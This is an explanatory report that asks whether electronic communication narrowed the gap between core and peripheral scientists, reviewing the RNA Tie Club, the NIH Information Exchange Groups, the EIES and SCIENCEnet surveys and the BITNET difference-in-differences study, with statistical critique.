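# Did Email, Preprint Servers and Online Forums Flatten Science's Invisible Colleges?

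## Invisible colleges and what flattening them would mean

An invisible college is an informal network of researchers at different institutions who exchange results and ideas before and outside formal publication. Its members hear of new work from people they know before it reaches a journal. From the 1970s on, as universities joined computer networks, many people expected electronic communication to open these circles to outsiders. Researchers have since tested that expectation on email, online archives of preprints (papers that circulate before peer review) and public forums. Flattening the invisible colleges would mean narrowing the gap between the people at the centre of a field and everyone else.

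Invisible colleges existed before email. In *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (1955), Francis Crick predicted that cells contain a set of "adaptor" molecules, one for each of the twenty amino acids that make up proteins. Biologists soon found the molecules and named them transfer RNA. Crick never published the eighteen-page paper. He sent it to the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty scientists, one per amino acid, whom the physicist George Gamow had picked to trade ideas about the genetic code. Few copies of such notes were made. The Wellcome Collection records forty copies of another club note, from May 1956. Anyone outside the club had to get a copy from a member or wait until 1957, when Crick presented the idea in a public lecture (described in *60 years ago, Francis Crick changed the logic of biology*).

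The club never admitted Marshall Nirenberg, according to his biographer and former colleague Frank Portugal in the National Library of Medicine's *A Tribute to Marshall Nirenberg* (2015). Nirenberg was a graduate student in 1955 and later a junior researcher at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Recognition in Moscow and Coming to a Cross Roads*, the historian Ruth Roy Harris, drawing on her interviews with him, writes that he applied in 1960 or 1961 to a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory where the leading people in the field presented their work. The laboratory turned him down. At about that time, he and Heinrich Matthaei found that an artificial RNA with one repeated unit made a cell extract produce a protein with one repeated amino acid, which gave them the first word of the genetic code. In August 1961 he presented the result in Moscow to an audience of 25 or 30. Crick,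 who had missed the talk, went looking for him and had him give it again to about a thousand people. Exclusion from the club evidently did not stop Nirenberg from making the discovery, but he needed the help of Crick, a member, to present it to a large audience.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price wrote a chapter on invisible colleges in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), and the sociologist Diana Crane wrote a book about them, *Invisible Colleges* (1972). In *How Scientists Communicate*, Crane (1989) recalls that the early studies tested whether scientists in a research area formed social groups in any meaningful sense or just read each other's papers, and found that they did form groups. She concedes that her data were very limited and that her model described change over time, although each study had observed its field at a single moment. She thinks later work mostly supported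 the model. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* puts the upper limit for such groups at around a hundred members. Output within science is very uneven. Finholt's *Collaboratories*, a review of research on laboratories that scientists share over a network, cites Price's estimate that 16 percent of scientists write about half of all publications.

The core of a field is the researchers who have ready access to leading colleagues and resources. The periphery is everyone who lacks that access because of location, rank, age or field.

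### An experiment by post

In 1961 the NIH began to widen one such circle without computers, through the Information Exchange Groups that Cobb (2017) describes in *The prehistory of biology preprints*. Members sent in preprints or comments, which the NIH copied and mailed to every other member at its own expense. The organisers first planned a group of leading investigators but soon opened membership to anyone above the level of graduate student, although the chair of each group made the final decision on who could join. By the end of 1965 there were 3,663 participants in 46 countries, and the NIH had mailed 2,561 different documents.

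People who already had a circle saw little need for this scheme. Crick had been sending his own papers round the RNA Tie Club for six years when he told the organiser that the idea filled him with horror. His colleague Sydney Brenner replied that "the informal contacts that already exist facilitate enough exchange of information", which was no doubt true for Brenner himself. Both men were responding in the scheme's early years. By 1965 Crick was proposing members for a new group on nucleic acids and the genetic code. James Watson and Marshall Nirenberg launched the group in 1966, and over 1,100 people signed up at once.

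The scheme ended in 1967, after the editors of thirteen biochemical journals agreed to reject any paper that had circulated through it and as its cost rose towards $400,000 a year. By then it had sent new papers to thousands of people. In surveys, 94 percent of the members who replied said that something they read had influenced a research decision. David Green, who as a founder of the scheme was not a neutral source, claimed that researchers outside the United States, some of them in communist countries, now kept up with developments as well as North Americans did. Over a third of the members did live abroad. The organisers had also hoped for more debate among scientists, but Cobb finds no evidence of it.

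### The decline of distance

Computer networks were expected to do the same thing for almost nothing. This expectation is a form of the decline-of-distance claim, which holds that cheap communication makes physical location unimportant. Such forecasts go back at least to the early 1980s, and in 1992 Richard O'Brien announced the "end of geography". The best-known version is *The Death of Distance* (1997) by Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*. In *Byte ride to everywhere*, a newspaper article from the time of the book, Cairncross noted that the price of a three-minute call from London to New York had fallen from £3.30 in 1986 to under 63p, and she expected that extra distance would eventually add nothing to the cost of a message. She inferred that companies could locate any work done with a keyboard and a screen anywhere in the world, limited mainly by time zones. She also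 expected the gap in information between rich and poor countries to disappear in time. The reviewer in In Trust's *Death of distance* answered "Well, we'll see" to the book's claim that the fall in prices would be "the single most important force shaping society" in the coming half-century.

Richard Zare, then chair of the US National Science Board, made a corresponding forecast for research in a 1997 editorial in *Science*. He described an era in which "knowledge is available to anyone, located anywhere, at any time". Finholt reads this as a break with the invisible college, because a larger share of scientists would help produce new knowledge.

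Cairncross was right about prices, but the step from lower prices to equality is weaker. Nirenberg was outside the RNA Tie Club because Gamow had not included him among the twenty people he chose, not because of the price of postage. When messages become cheaper, senders still choose who receives them. Finholt reports an argument by Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson that cheap communication could even make senders more selective. A scientist who can write to anyone may write mostly to people of similar status, training and method, wherever in the world they work. The circle would then stay closed even though distance mattered less. A later column on VoxEU, a website where economists present their research, reports evidence that information crossed national borders more easily after 1990 than before. It concludes that distance matters less than it did but still matters for many older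 technologies.

Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. This report's question matters to their field because they exchange much of their work on public forums, in Slack workspaces (private group chats) and in shared offices in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Three patterns of gain

Whether electronic communication flattened science depends on who gained more from it. The usual starting point is the peripherality hypothesis, which Finholt takes from a 1991 book by Lee Sproull and Sara Kiesler, who studied electronic communication in organisations. In his wording, electronic communication may benefit everyone alike, benefit the advantaged more, or benefit the disadvantaged more. This version is so broad that almost no evidence could count against it. Evidence could count against the narrower claim that electronic communication changes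 the positions of peripheral and core people by different amounts.

Two years later, Sproull and Kiesler graphed the possible patterns with two co-authors in *Returns to Science* (Hesse et al., 1993). The graph has a scientist's network use on the horizontal axis and scientific results on the vertical axis, with separate lines for core and peripheral scientists. Each pattern has its own rationale.

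- **Equal gains.** Networks save time that scientists would otherwise spend travelling to instruments, searching databases by hand or tracking down references. An hour saved is worth the same to everybody, so the two lines rise at the same slope. The core line may start higher, and it then stays higher by the same distance.
- **Larger gains for the periphery.** Core scientists already have instruments, data and colleagues within reach. A scientist at a small teaching college has few of these, and a network connection supplies them for the first time. The peripheral line is steeper.
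- **Larger gains for the core.** Scientists who are already productive have the projects, skills and contacts to make the most of a new resource. The core line is steeper, a process that the article calls "rich-get-richer".

To find out which pattern a set of data fits, a researcher can use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In its simplest form the equation is:

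outcome = a + b × use + c × core + d × (use × core)

Here "use" is the amount of network use, and "core" is 1 for a core scientist and 0 for a peripheral one. For a peripheral scientist, the last two terms are zero, and each extra unit of use is associated with an increase of b in the outcome. For a core scientist, the increase is b + d. The core's advantage at zero use is c. The coefficient on the interaction between use and core, d, is the difference between the two slopes. If d is zero, both groups gain equally per unit of use. The periphery gains more if d is negative, and the core gains more if d is positive.

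Core status can't be observed directly, so studies need proxies for it. Hesse and colleagues surveyed oceanographers and found some evidence of larger gains at the periphery. They used three proxies: years since the doctorate, work in the field's main branch (physical oceanography), and an employer on the coast. They defined "peripheral" as removed from the resources that good research needs. They counted young scientists as peripheral, and also scientists, mostly older, who had trained before new methods such as satellite sensing arrived. Because one person can be close to some resources and far from others, a study has to specify which ones its peripheral scientists lack.

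The sign of d also has limits. A survey at one date compares heavy users with light users, and the heavy users may have been more productive before they logged on. A d too small to distinguish from zero may reflect either a small sample or equal gains. And d compares gains per unit of use, but the gap between the two groups also depends on how much each group uses the network. Suppose a daily hour online brings a peripheral scientist one extra paper a year and a core scientist half a paper. If the peripheral scientist spends one hour a day online and the core scientist four, the peripheral scientist gains one paper and the core scientist two, so the periphery falls further behind despite having the steeper line.

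### What to measure

The word "outcome" in the equation can stand for very different things. Four of them recur in the research on this question.

**Access** is being able to read new work as soon as the core can. The Information Exchange Groups improved access for thousands of people. The decline-of-distance claim is most plausible for access, because an extra copy of a file costs almost nothing and takes up nobody's time.

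**Contact** is who exchanges messages with, gets feedback from or writes papers with whom. It requires both people to be willing, and a leading scientist can answer only so many letters. It can also depend on luck and on who works nearby. Shortly before Moscow, Nirenberg needed to know what would dissolve the protein he had made. He went to the laboratory directly below his to ask where he could look it up. Michael Sela, a visitor there, had just prepared some of the solvent and was, Nirenberg told Harris, the only person in the world who knew the answer.

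**Output** is how much research a person or an institution produces. Researchers often measure it by counting papers, which is easy, but papers vary greatly in value.

**Recognition** covers citations, readers, invitations, jobs and awards. Much of it is scarce by design. Every scientist in a field can have access to every preprint, but the number of professorships and prizes doesn't increase if they all double their output.

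A change in one measure does not necessarily change another. In the summer of 1961, Nirenberg had done first-rate work but had almost no recognition. A single invitation from Crick brought him recognition within days.

Even when only papers are counted, whether the gap between core and peripheral scientists has narrowed can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a core scientist publishes 4 papers a year and a peripheral one publishes 1, and after both join a network they publish 5 and 2. The difference is still 3 papers, but the ratio has fallen from 4:1 to 2.5:1. If the core scientist had gone up to 6 instead, the difference would have grown to 4 papers while the ratio fell to 3:1, so the gap would have widened by one measure and narrowed by the other.

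The choice between gap and ratio can go unstated in a regression. Most counts of papers are low and a few are very high, so researchers often replace each count with its logarithm, as Hesse and colleagues did. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes. In the first example both scientists gain one paper, so an analysis in plain counts gives an interaction of zero, the pattern of equal gains. In natural logarithms the core scientist gains 0.22 and the peripheral one 0.69, so the interaction is −0.47 and the same four numbers fit the pattern of larger gains for the periphery. Saying that a network "flattened" a science therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the measure and, if it is a count, specifies the gap or the ratio.

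## Early email and computer conferencing

In 1976 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited groups of researchers to try out the Electronic Information Exchange System (EIES), a computer system for scientists who worked far apart. According to *Computer Networks as Social Networks* (1996), it was modelled on a government network for emergency communications. EIES ran on one minicomputer that could serve 32 people at a time. Members dialled in from a terminal, directly or over a commercial network that cost $3.75 an hour. They could send private messages, look each other up in a directory and write in "conferences", group discussions with a permanent transcript.

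The NSF wanted groups of 10 to 50 people who shared a research problem. Four groups started in late 1977, and the NSF chose three more in 1978. Hiltz (1981) evaluated the trials in *The impact of a computerized conferencing system on scientific research communities*. She asked whether EIES would shrink each specialty to a smaller core and cut everyone else off more completely, or whether members would use the time they saved to write to more people. She also asked whether it would help unknown researchers at small colleges more than scientists who were already productive, or the reverse.

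### The social networks group

One of the groups was made up of researchers who studied social networks, the ties between people, which was then a new specialty. The University of Oxford's *EIES data sets* covers 32 of them: 17 sociologists, six anthropologists, six psychologists and three mathematicians or statisticians. Linton Freeman, who led the group, and his wife Sue Freeman asked the members about their ties to each other when the trial began and again seven months later. Bioconductor, a software project that distributes the data, dates the two rounds of questions to January and September 1978. The Freemans published the results as *A Semi-Visible College* (1980), and Hiltz reproduces their tables.

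Twenty-nine members answered both times. Each could name 28 others, which makes 812 possible ties, because A can name B as a friend without B naming A. The Freemans calculated what share of these ties existed.

| Relation | Before | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of or read | 62% | 77% |
| Had met | 49% | 68% |
| Friend | 14% | 22% |
| Close personal friend | 5% | 6% |

Although 21 of the 29 members had just attended a two-day meeting, fewer than half of the pairs had met at the start, which Hiltz found "somewhat amazing." But ties among those 21 people make up only 420 of the 812 possible ties, or 52 percent. The meeting alone could explain nearly all the pairs who said they had met.

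The rise to 68 percent is less impressive than it looks because the questionnaire counted people as having "met" if they had exchanged letters, phone calls or messages in a computer conference. Some increase was therefore almost inevitable. The growth in friendships, by about 65 ties, is better evidence that members became closer, but the Freemans conceded that other events during the seven months might have caused it. Friendships that began at the two-day meeting could also have grown without a computer, and the Freemans had no comparison group to rule this out.

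The Freemans also counted the steps between members through friends of friends. At first, chains of friends connected 728 of the 812 pairs, with an average of 2.76 steps. Seven months later they connected every pair, with an average of 2.18. When only close friendships counted, the number of connected pairs rose from 96 to 221, but the average distance also rose, from 2.01 steps to 3.13, because the average covers only connected pairs and the newly connected ones had long chains between them. The Freemans concluded that small cliques had begun to join into a community.

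These are totals for the whole group, so they don't show whether little-known members gained more ties than well-known ones. A researcher could investigate that by comparing the new ties of much-cited and little-cited members, using the surviving data in UC Irvine's *Freeman's EIES Networks*. The dataset includes 32 researchers' acquaintance ratings from both dates and the number of messages each sent to each of the others. It also divides the researchers into two equal groups, with 12 citations as the dividing line.

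### Conferences and private mail

Hiltz also surveyed the members of the other groups. After 18 to 24 months, 72 percent of the 102 people who answered had got to know at least one person through EIES. Those who used it most had made the most contacts. A third of those who spent over 100 hours online had got to know eleven or more people, while about half of those who spent under 20 hours had got to know no one. It is unclear whether heavy use led to contacts or contacts led to heavy use, since members who found congenial colleagues had a reason to keep logging in.

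Some people at the periphery benefited. One member who had not yet finished a doctorate told Hiltz that EIES had put their ideas alongside those of experts years earlier than they could have expected. Another had been able to ask leading members of the field for help with current research problems. But both had already been admitted to one of the groups, and the trial could not show what happened to researchers who had not. Hiltz also reported no increase in publications, so the clearest gains were in contact between researchers.

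Hiltz compared EIES with a plainer service called TELEMAIL, which the NSF had funded for theoretical computer scientists. The leader of that group described their field as small, with a "well developed grapevine" in which most active researchers already knew each other. They used TELEMAIL almost entirely for private messages about joint papers, refereeing and conference plans. When Hiltz set up a shared file and asked for copies of their messages to study, one person sent some and everyone else ignored her.

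Both sets of users rated their system for "getting to know someone", on a scale from 1 (completely satisfactory) to 7 (completely unsatisfactory). EIES averaged 3.3 and TELEMAIL 4.8. Hiltz attributed the difference to design, since EIES had a public directory and group discussions. The computer scientists on TELEMAIL may also have had fewer strangers left to meet. Only 22 of them replied to this questionnaire, and Hiltz thought the groups differed in too many ways for a statistical test. Still, her explanation is plausible, because a newcomer can join a group discussion without knowing anyone in it but has to know whom to write to before sending a private message. Email could therefore strengthen an invisible college without bringing in anyone new.

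Even among the EIES groups, the effects differed by field. In the futures research group, which had the largest and most active conference, no member reported using the post or telephone more as a result. In one group that argued over competing theories, 37 percent of members used the post more and 33 percent used it less.

### The oceanography survey

Oceanographers had a much larger network called SCIENCEnet. It was run by Omnet, a firm that a physical oceanographer founded in 1980, and had about 4,000 subscribers by the early 1990s. The service had mailboxes in 45 countries and satellite links to research ships, and it carried email, bulletin boards, ship schedules and over 200 project mailing lists. Research grants or departments usually covered subscribers' monthly fees and usage charges.

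In September 1988 Hesse and colleagues sent a 93-item questionnaire to 338 SCIENCEnet users. They had chosen 150 at random from the users with above-median activity and 150 from those below the median, and had added 38 of the heaviest users. They received 257 replies, a response rate of 76 percent. They then looked at three outcomes:

- **Papers:** the number of articles that a scientist had published in refereed journals in the previous year.
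- **Recognition:** a score based on whether, in the past five years, the scientist had won an award or served on a major professional committee, an editorial board or a national advisory committee.
- **Acquaintances:** the number of physical oceanographers whom the scientist knew.

Scientists who used the network more published more papers, received more recognition and had more acquaintances. The standardised coefficients for network use were .28 for papers, .27 for recognition and .31 for acquaintances, and chance would produce coefficients this large less than about once in a thousand times. The coefficient for papers means that a scientist whose network use was one standard deviation higher published about .28 of a standard deviation more, on a logarithmic scale, when the other factors in the equation were equal. Those factors included years since the doctorate and the prestige of the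 scientist's institution.

The pattern did not hold for the heaviest users. They published an average of 1.5 papers a year, compared with 2.7 for the rest of the above-median users and 1.8 for the below-median users. They knew by far the most oceanographers, and they spent 43 percent of their working time on planning and administration. Hesse and colleagues had oversampled this group, so they excluded it from the regressions, along with everyone who lacked a doctorate, which left about 160 scientists.

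The survey also did not compare scientists who had email with scientists who had none. The below-median users exchanged only 1.9 messages a day on SCIENCEnet, but they exchanged another 2.9 on other networks. The above-median users exchanged 4.8 on SCIENCEnet and 1.0 elsewhere, so the two groups' totals were quite close, at 4.8 and 5.8 messages a day. The measure of use in the regressions was also rough, because it came from the scientists' own reports, which correlated at only .50 with their recorded activity.

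Hesse and colleagues said that their results could not prove that network use raises productivity. Productive scientists have more results to discuss, and because grants often paid for SCIENCEnet, winning grants may have led to heavy use.

### Did the periphery gain more?

Hesse and colleagues claimed that peripheral oceanographers gained more than core ones. They based this claim on nine interaction terms, one for each combination of the three outcomes and their three markers of core status. A negative term indicates a larger gain for peripheral oceanographers.

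| Outcome | Seniority | Physical oceanography | Coastal employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | −.05 | .05 | −.14 (p = .07) |
| Recognition | −.14 (p = .07) | −.05 | −.05 |
| Acquaintances | −.03 | −.05 | −.01 |

Eight of the nine terms are negative, but most are close to zero. The terms describe the same scientists and related outcomes, so their signs are not independent, and the chance of getting eight or more negatives cannot be taken as the roughly 2 percent it would be for nine independent coin tosses.

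The claim therefore depends mainly on the two terms of −.14, which Hesse and colleagues called statistically significant. A p-value of .07 means that, if core and peripheral scientists gained equally, chance would produce a term at least this far from zero 7 percent of the time. The usual limit is 5 percent, which Hesse and colleagues used elsewhere in the article. They also ran nine tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real differences, two or more would have a p-value of .07 or lower about 13 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval for each term runs from roughly −.29 to .01, so the data fit an effect twice the estimated size about as well as they fit no effect.

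The definition of "peripheral" is also a problem. The regressions compare scientists at coastal institutions with those more than five miles inland or outside the contiguous United States, so an oceanographer in Hawaii counted as peripheral. Hesse and colleagues note that the inland scientists worked mainly at places such as NASA and US Navy facilities and used satellite data more than coastal scientists did. The inland group hardly lacked resources. In the regressions, coastal scientists also had no significant advantage in papers, recognition or acquaintances. Finholt nevertheless writes in his review that SCIENCEnet helped inland scientists overcome the disadvantage of their location, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

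Young scientists are a better example of a periphery, since recognition did rise with seniority. But the recognition score had only four components, so a senior scientist who already had three or four of them could not score much higher, however much email they sent. This limit could make recognition appear to rise more steeply with email use among young scientists, even if email did equally little for everyone's standing.

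Hesse and colleagues were also inconsistent about who belonged to the periphery. In a separate analysis of satellite and other remote sensing use, network use was more strongly linked to remote sensing among older scientists (the interaction with seniority was positive, at .21). They interpreted this, too, as a larger gain for the periphery, reasoning that older scientists tend to adopt new methods late. That may be true of satellite data. But if young scientists count as peripheral when the interaction is negative and older scientists do when it is positive, either result supports the hypothesis.

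Hesse and colleagues didn't test whether scientists at low-prestige institutions, the most obvious kind of peripheral scientist, gained more from each unit of use. They rated the prestige of each scientist's institution as low, medium or high, but used the rating only as a control. They did find that frequent users worked at more prestigious institutions, so even if the gain per unit of use was the same everywhere, scientists at those institutions would have gained more in total.

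Their sample was also more elite than the field. Compared with over 5,700 ocean scientists and engineers in a 1987 survey by the American Geophysical Union, it had a larger share of people with doctorates and of researchers at academic and non-profit institutions. About 61 percent of the sample were physical oceanographers, compared with 21 percent of the wider group. Hesse and colleagues acknowledged that, compared with the average Union member, everyone on SCIENCEnet belonged to the core. They doubted that a college teacher of ocean science would have much use for research ship schedules. Their survey is fairly good evidence that active oceanographers used the network heavily, but weak evidence that it helped outsiders.

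### Committee work and browsing

Hesse and colleagues also asked what scientists used email for. Using it for professional committee work was associated with more papers (.28) and more recognition (.35). Browsing bulletin boards for new ideas and people was associated with knowing more oceanographers (.18) but with less recognition (−.16), and had no clear link with the number of papers.

These results suggest that email benefits insiders who run the field and not outsiders who read along, but the result for recognition is partly circular. Two of the four components of the recognition score were service on a major professional committee and on a national advisory committee, and people who sit on committees will naturally send more email about them. The link with papers doesn't have this flaw, but being on a committee may just be a mark of an established scientist.

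Hesse and colleagues concluded more broadly that communication within working relationships brings benefits, while more individual uses such as browsing do not. Their figures support this only for committees. Email for collaboration and email to funders had no statistically significant link with any of the three outcomes, even though about nine in ten respondents used email to collaborate. The link between browsing and acquaintances is also uncertain because the survey counted only acquaintances who were physical oceanographers, and this analysis did not control for whether the respondent was one too.

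### Later surveys and differences between fields

Later research added little support for the idea that email helped scientists on the periphery. John Walsh, one of Hesse's co-authors, and T. Bayma interviewed academic scientists in four fields for *The Virtual College* (1996). They found signs of new patterns of collaboration, more communication within collaborations and some effects on peripheral scientists. But all of these depended heavily on the kind of access people had and the social setting into which email was introduced.

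Finholt describes a survey by Walsh and Maloney of 399 scientists in experimental biology, mathematics, physics and sociology. Scientists who used email more were more productive. Walsh and Maloney found only slight evidence that peripheral scientists benefited more, and email did not change those scientists' position relative to the core. Finholt also reports that Cohen (1996) found little sign of an equalising effect among academics. These results fit equal gains better than the conclusion Hesse and colleagues drew from the oceanographers.

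Finholt suggests that email alone may be too little to help scientists on the periphery. In his view, a true test would need a network that also let people use instruments remotely and gave them better access to data. This is a fair objection to the oceanography survey, because SCIENCEnet did not connect its users to supercomputers or ocean sensors or store raw data. But if he is right, email by itself may not flatten a field.

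Fields differed in how readily they took to networks. In the 1990s mathematicians and computer scientists were the heaviest users, and social scientists lagged until about the end of the decade. Fields that shared large databases or circulated preprints had more to gain from going online than fields whose researchers got most of their evidence from their own laboratories. By 2003, astronomers in Europe relied on shared archives and databases, while economists and computer scientists there relied more on the web to find and post their work. European psychologists got less of their information online than researchers in most other fields, but they were the most active users of email and other ways of keeping in touch.

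The heaviest users of networks had also changed. In American surveys from the 1990s, younger and lower-ranked academics tended to use networks more than their seniors did, which raised hopes that outsiders were using email to catch up. Among nearly 1,500 scientists in seven European countries in 2003, senior researchers and research managers used networks more than junior researchers did. Younger scientists still had an advantage, but men were more likely than women to have a personal web page, and there was no general sign that disadvantaged groups were using the internet to catch up.

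The two patterns may reflect different stages of adoption. When few established scientists used email, a junior researcher could gain an advantage by learning it early. Once nearly everyone used it, scientists had to be online just to keep up, and those with the most colleagues and projects had the most to write about. Heavy use by junior researchers in the 1990s also does not prove that they gained more from email.

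## BITNET and collaboration between universities

The oceanography survey could not separate the effects of email from the habits of the scientists who used it most. A better test needs a network that reached different institutions at known dates, as BITNET did. BITNET ("Because It's There Network") began in May 1981 with a line between the City University of New York and Yale. Members could send email and files, exchange messages in real time and join mailing lists on almost 3,000 topics, according to *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022). On one list, organic chemists could swap papers and programs and announce openings for joint work. BITNET included scholars from every field, whereas some other networks of the time served only defence or computer science.

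To join BITNET, a university had to lease a telephone line to an existing member, contribute some storage and computing power, and let a later member connect through it. Membership was free until 1986, but the line could be expensive if the other members were far away. Three US universities were on the network in 1981, 36 in 1983, 133 in 1985, 248 in 1987 and 365 in 1990. At its peak in the early 1990s, BITNET linked about 1,400 organisations in 49 countries. By the time it closed in 1996, the internet had replaced it.

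Because universities joined BITNET in different years, researchers can compare those that had just joined with those that had not, using a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose a group of universities joins in 1985, and between 1984 and 1988 the number of pairs among them that write papers together rises from 2 to 5 per 1,000. Over the same years, the rate among universities still outside the network rises from 1 to 2 per 1,000. The estimated effect of the network is the first group's increase of 3 minus the second group's increase of 1, or 2 per 1,000. Subtracting removes the influence of any lasting difference between the groups and of any change that affected both equally. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the network.

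That assumption is more believable for BITNET than for a service that scientists signed up to themselves. The directors of university computing centres decided whether to join, and Ira Fuchs, one of BITNET's founders, recruited them by letter and telephone. Still, a university with ambitious research plans might have both joined early and looked for more partners.

### Following 36,315 pairs

The economists Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) applied the method to electrical engineering in *Restructuring Research*. They collected 16,495 papers published in seven leading journals from 1981 to 1991 and noted where the authors worked. The papers came from 720 institutions, including 270 US universities. Those universities form 36,315 possible pairs (270 × 269 / 2), or 399,465 "pair-years" over the eleven years. By 1990, 225 of the universities had joined BITNET.

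For each pair and year, Agrawal and Goldfarb recorded whether the two universities had published at least one paper together. They treated a university as connected from the year after it joined, to allow for the delay before a paper appears. Their equation was:

collaboration(i, j, t) = β × both(i, j, t) + α × X(i, j, t) + φ(i, j) + μ(t) + ε(i, j, t)

The two universities are i and j, and t is the year. "Collaboration" is 1 if they published together that year and 0 if they did not. "Both" is 1 if both were on BITNET, and β is the effect of BITNET. X is four measures of the pair's research in electrical engineering: papers written without outside partners, doctorates awarded, postdoctoral researchers and research spending. φ is a separate constant for every pair, so the equation compares each pair with its own past. μ is a constant for every year, which accounts for changes common to all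 pairs, and ε is the variation the other terms leave unexplained.

When both universities were on BITNET, about 3.2 of every 1,000 pair-years produced a joint paper, compared with 0.7 when at least one was not. This difference of 2.4 falls to 0.85 after allowing for the pair and year constants, and to 0.67 after adding the four measures in X. So nearly three-quarters of the apparent advantage came from which universities joined, when they joined and how much research they did.

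### How large was the effect?

The final estimate of β is 0.000667, or less than one extra case of collaboration per 1,000 pair-years. Both universities were on BITNET in 100,974 pair-years, so this implies about 67 extra cases in eleven years, out of the 318 that occurred. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 28 to 107 extra cases.

Agrawal and Goldfarb describe this as a 40 percent increase, apparently by dividing 0.000667 by 0.00165, the average number of joint papers per pair-year. But the equation predicts whether a pair published together at all, and dividing by the average of that outcome, 0.00134, gives 50 percent. Both averages differ from the rate that connected pairs would have had without BITNET, which is about 2.5 per 1,000 (their actual rate minus the estimated effect). Compared with that rate, the increase is 27 percent. A different model in the working paper, which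 estimates the proportional change directly, puts it at 37 percent. The relative increase was probably substantial, but it was from a low base, since only 383 of the 36,315 pairs ever published together in these journals during the period.

Agrawal and Goldfarb also checked whether collaboration rose when only one university in a pair had joined. The two could not yet email each other over BITNET, so a rise would have pointed to some other cause. They found no rise then, nor in the years before both universities joined. Collaboration began to pick up a year after both had joined and was noticeably higher after two or three years, but the estimates for single years are imprecise. Only the estimate for five or more years after joining is significant at the 5 percent level, and it comes entirely from pairs in which both universities had joined by the mid-1980s.

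### Top, middle and bottom tiers

To see which universities gained, Agrawal and Goldfarb ranked the 270 by NSF funding in 1977–80, divided them into three tiers of 90, and estimated BITNET's effect separately for each combination of tiers.

| Pair | Pairs that ever collaborated | Extra collaborating pairs per 1,000 pair-years | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top and top | 200 of 4,005 | −1.64 | 1.56 |
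| Top and middle | 89 of 8,100 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Top and bottom | 51 of 8,100 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Middle and middle | 17 of 4,005 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Middle and bottom | 18 of 8,100 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Bottom and bottom | 8 of 4,005 | −0.40 | 0.23 |

Agrawal and Goldfarb found a gain of 133 percent for pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university, the only gain significant at the 5 percent level. They also found this gain when they ranked the universities in three other ways, although the ranking based on papers published in the 1970s also showed a gain for middle and bottom pairs. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) again concluded that middle-tier universities had gained most, largely by working more with top-tier ones.

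Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that top and middle-tier universities divided the work. A top university might win the grants and run the expensive equipment, then send data over BITNET to a middle-tier department for analysis. This would explain why two top universities, which could each do everything themselves, gained less from the network. Agrawal and Goldfarb did not test this explanation, and they mention others, such as easier supervision of a distant partner.

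After joining BITNET, middle-tier universities published about 0.23 more papers a year in the seven journals, though this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. For top-tier universities the estimate is −0.08, but its standard error is 0.66, so a gain of one paper a year is well within the margin of error. It is therefore unclear from these estimates whether the absolute gap in papers between the tiers narrowed, but the proportional gap probably did. In a model of proportional changes, output rose by about 57 percent at middle-tier universities and 3 percent at top-tier ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance alone. Agrawal and Goldfarb are especially cautious about these results because a university that joined BITNET may have been improving for other reasons.

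The 90 universities in the bottom tier had no significant gain in papers, so BITNET seems to have brought in the institutions next to the core but not those furthest from it.

### Nearby partners gained most

Agrawal and Goldfarb found that BITNET increased collaboration between top-tier and middle-tier universities most when the two were close together. It added 14.2 collaborating pairs per 1,000 pair-years when the universities were within 100 kilometres of each other, and between 1.2 and 2.3 when they were further apart, depending on the distance. Nearby pairs include the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University in the Boston area, and the University of Pennsylvania and Drexel University in Philadelphia. Cheaper messages would be expected to help distant partners most, since they save the most on travel and long-distance calls.

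A likely reason is that email works best alongside meetings. Researchers in the same city can come up with an idea at a seminar and then exchange data and drafts by email. Strangers on opposite coasts can also email each other, but the network is less useful to them because they have no seminar where they can meet.

BITNET brought more universities into research with the leading departments. But the universities that gained most per pair were already near a leading department, which favours agglomeration, the gathering of productive people in a few places. A middle-tier university in Boston moved towards the core much faster than an equally good one in a remote state. The difference between higher- and lower-ranked universities could therefore shrink even as regional differences grew.

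Distant collaboration still increased. The estimate for all top and middle pairs is 1.8, close to the estimates for the distant ones, which implies that few of these pairs were less than 100 kilometres apart. Nearby pairs gained far more each, but probably account for less than half of the extra collaborations. Agrawal and Goldfarb stated in the abstract of an early draft that BITNET had increased collaboration between distant institutions, but they left this out of the later abstracts.

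The claim that email helped nearby pairs most is well supported for pairs of one top-tier and one middle-tier university, but uncertain for universities in general. Across all pairs, the estimate for those within 100 kilometres is 3.5, with a standard error of 3.1. The only statistically significant gains are for pairs more than 1,000 kilometres apart.

### Former students and other limits

Agrawal and Goldfarb looked up the careers of the researchers behind 163 of the collaborations. In nearly three-quarters of them, the partners had once been at the same institution, usually as professor and student or professor and postdoctoral researcher. A former student who had taken a job at a middle-tier university could now keep working with an old supervisor at a top one, which would add a new institution to the network but not a new person.

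The share of collaborations involving people who had been at the same institution also depended on distance. It was over 80 percent for partners more than 100 kilometres apart and 44 percent for those within 100 kilometres. It seems that people could find new partners nearby, while long-distance collaborations mostly continued old relationships. The 44 percent figure comes from only 39 collaborations, and Agrawal and Goldfarb hesitate to draw strong conclusions from it. They also do not compare the shares before and after BITNET, so BITNET may not have changed them.

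The study also lacks an instrument, meaning something that affected when a university joined BITNET but did not otherwise affect its collaborations. The price of the telephone line would not qualify, because it depended on how close the other members were, and proximity makes collaboration easier anyway. Without an instrument, Agrawal and Goldfarb say only that BITNET "facilitated" collaboration. Personal computers and the typesetting program TeX spread in the same decade. Federal research money had also been moving towards middle-tier universities, and the share going to the ten largest research institutions fell from 37 percent in 1958 to 20 percent by 1990. These changes could explain the results only if they happened to reach pairs of universities at about the time both joined BITNET.

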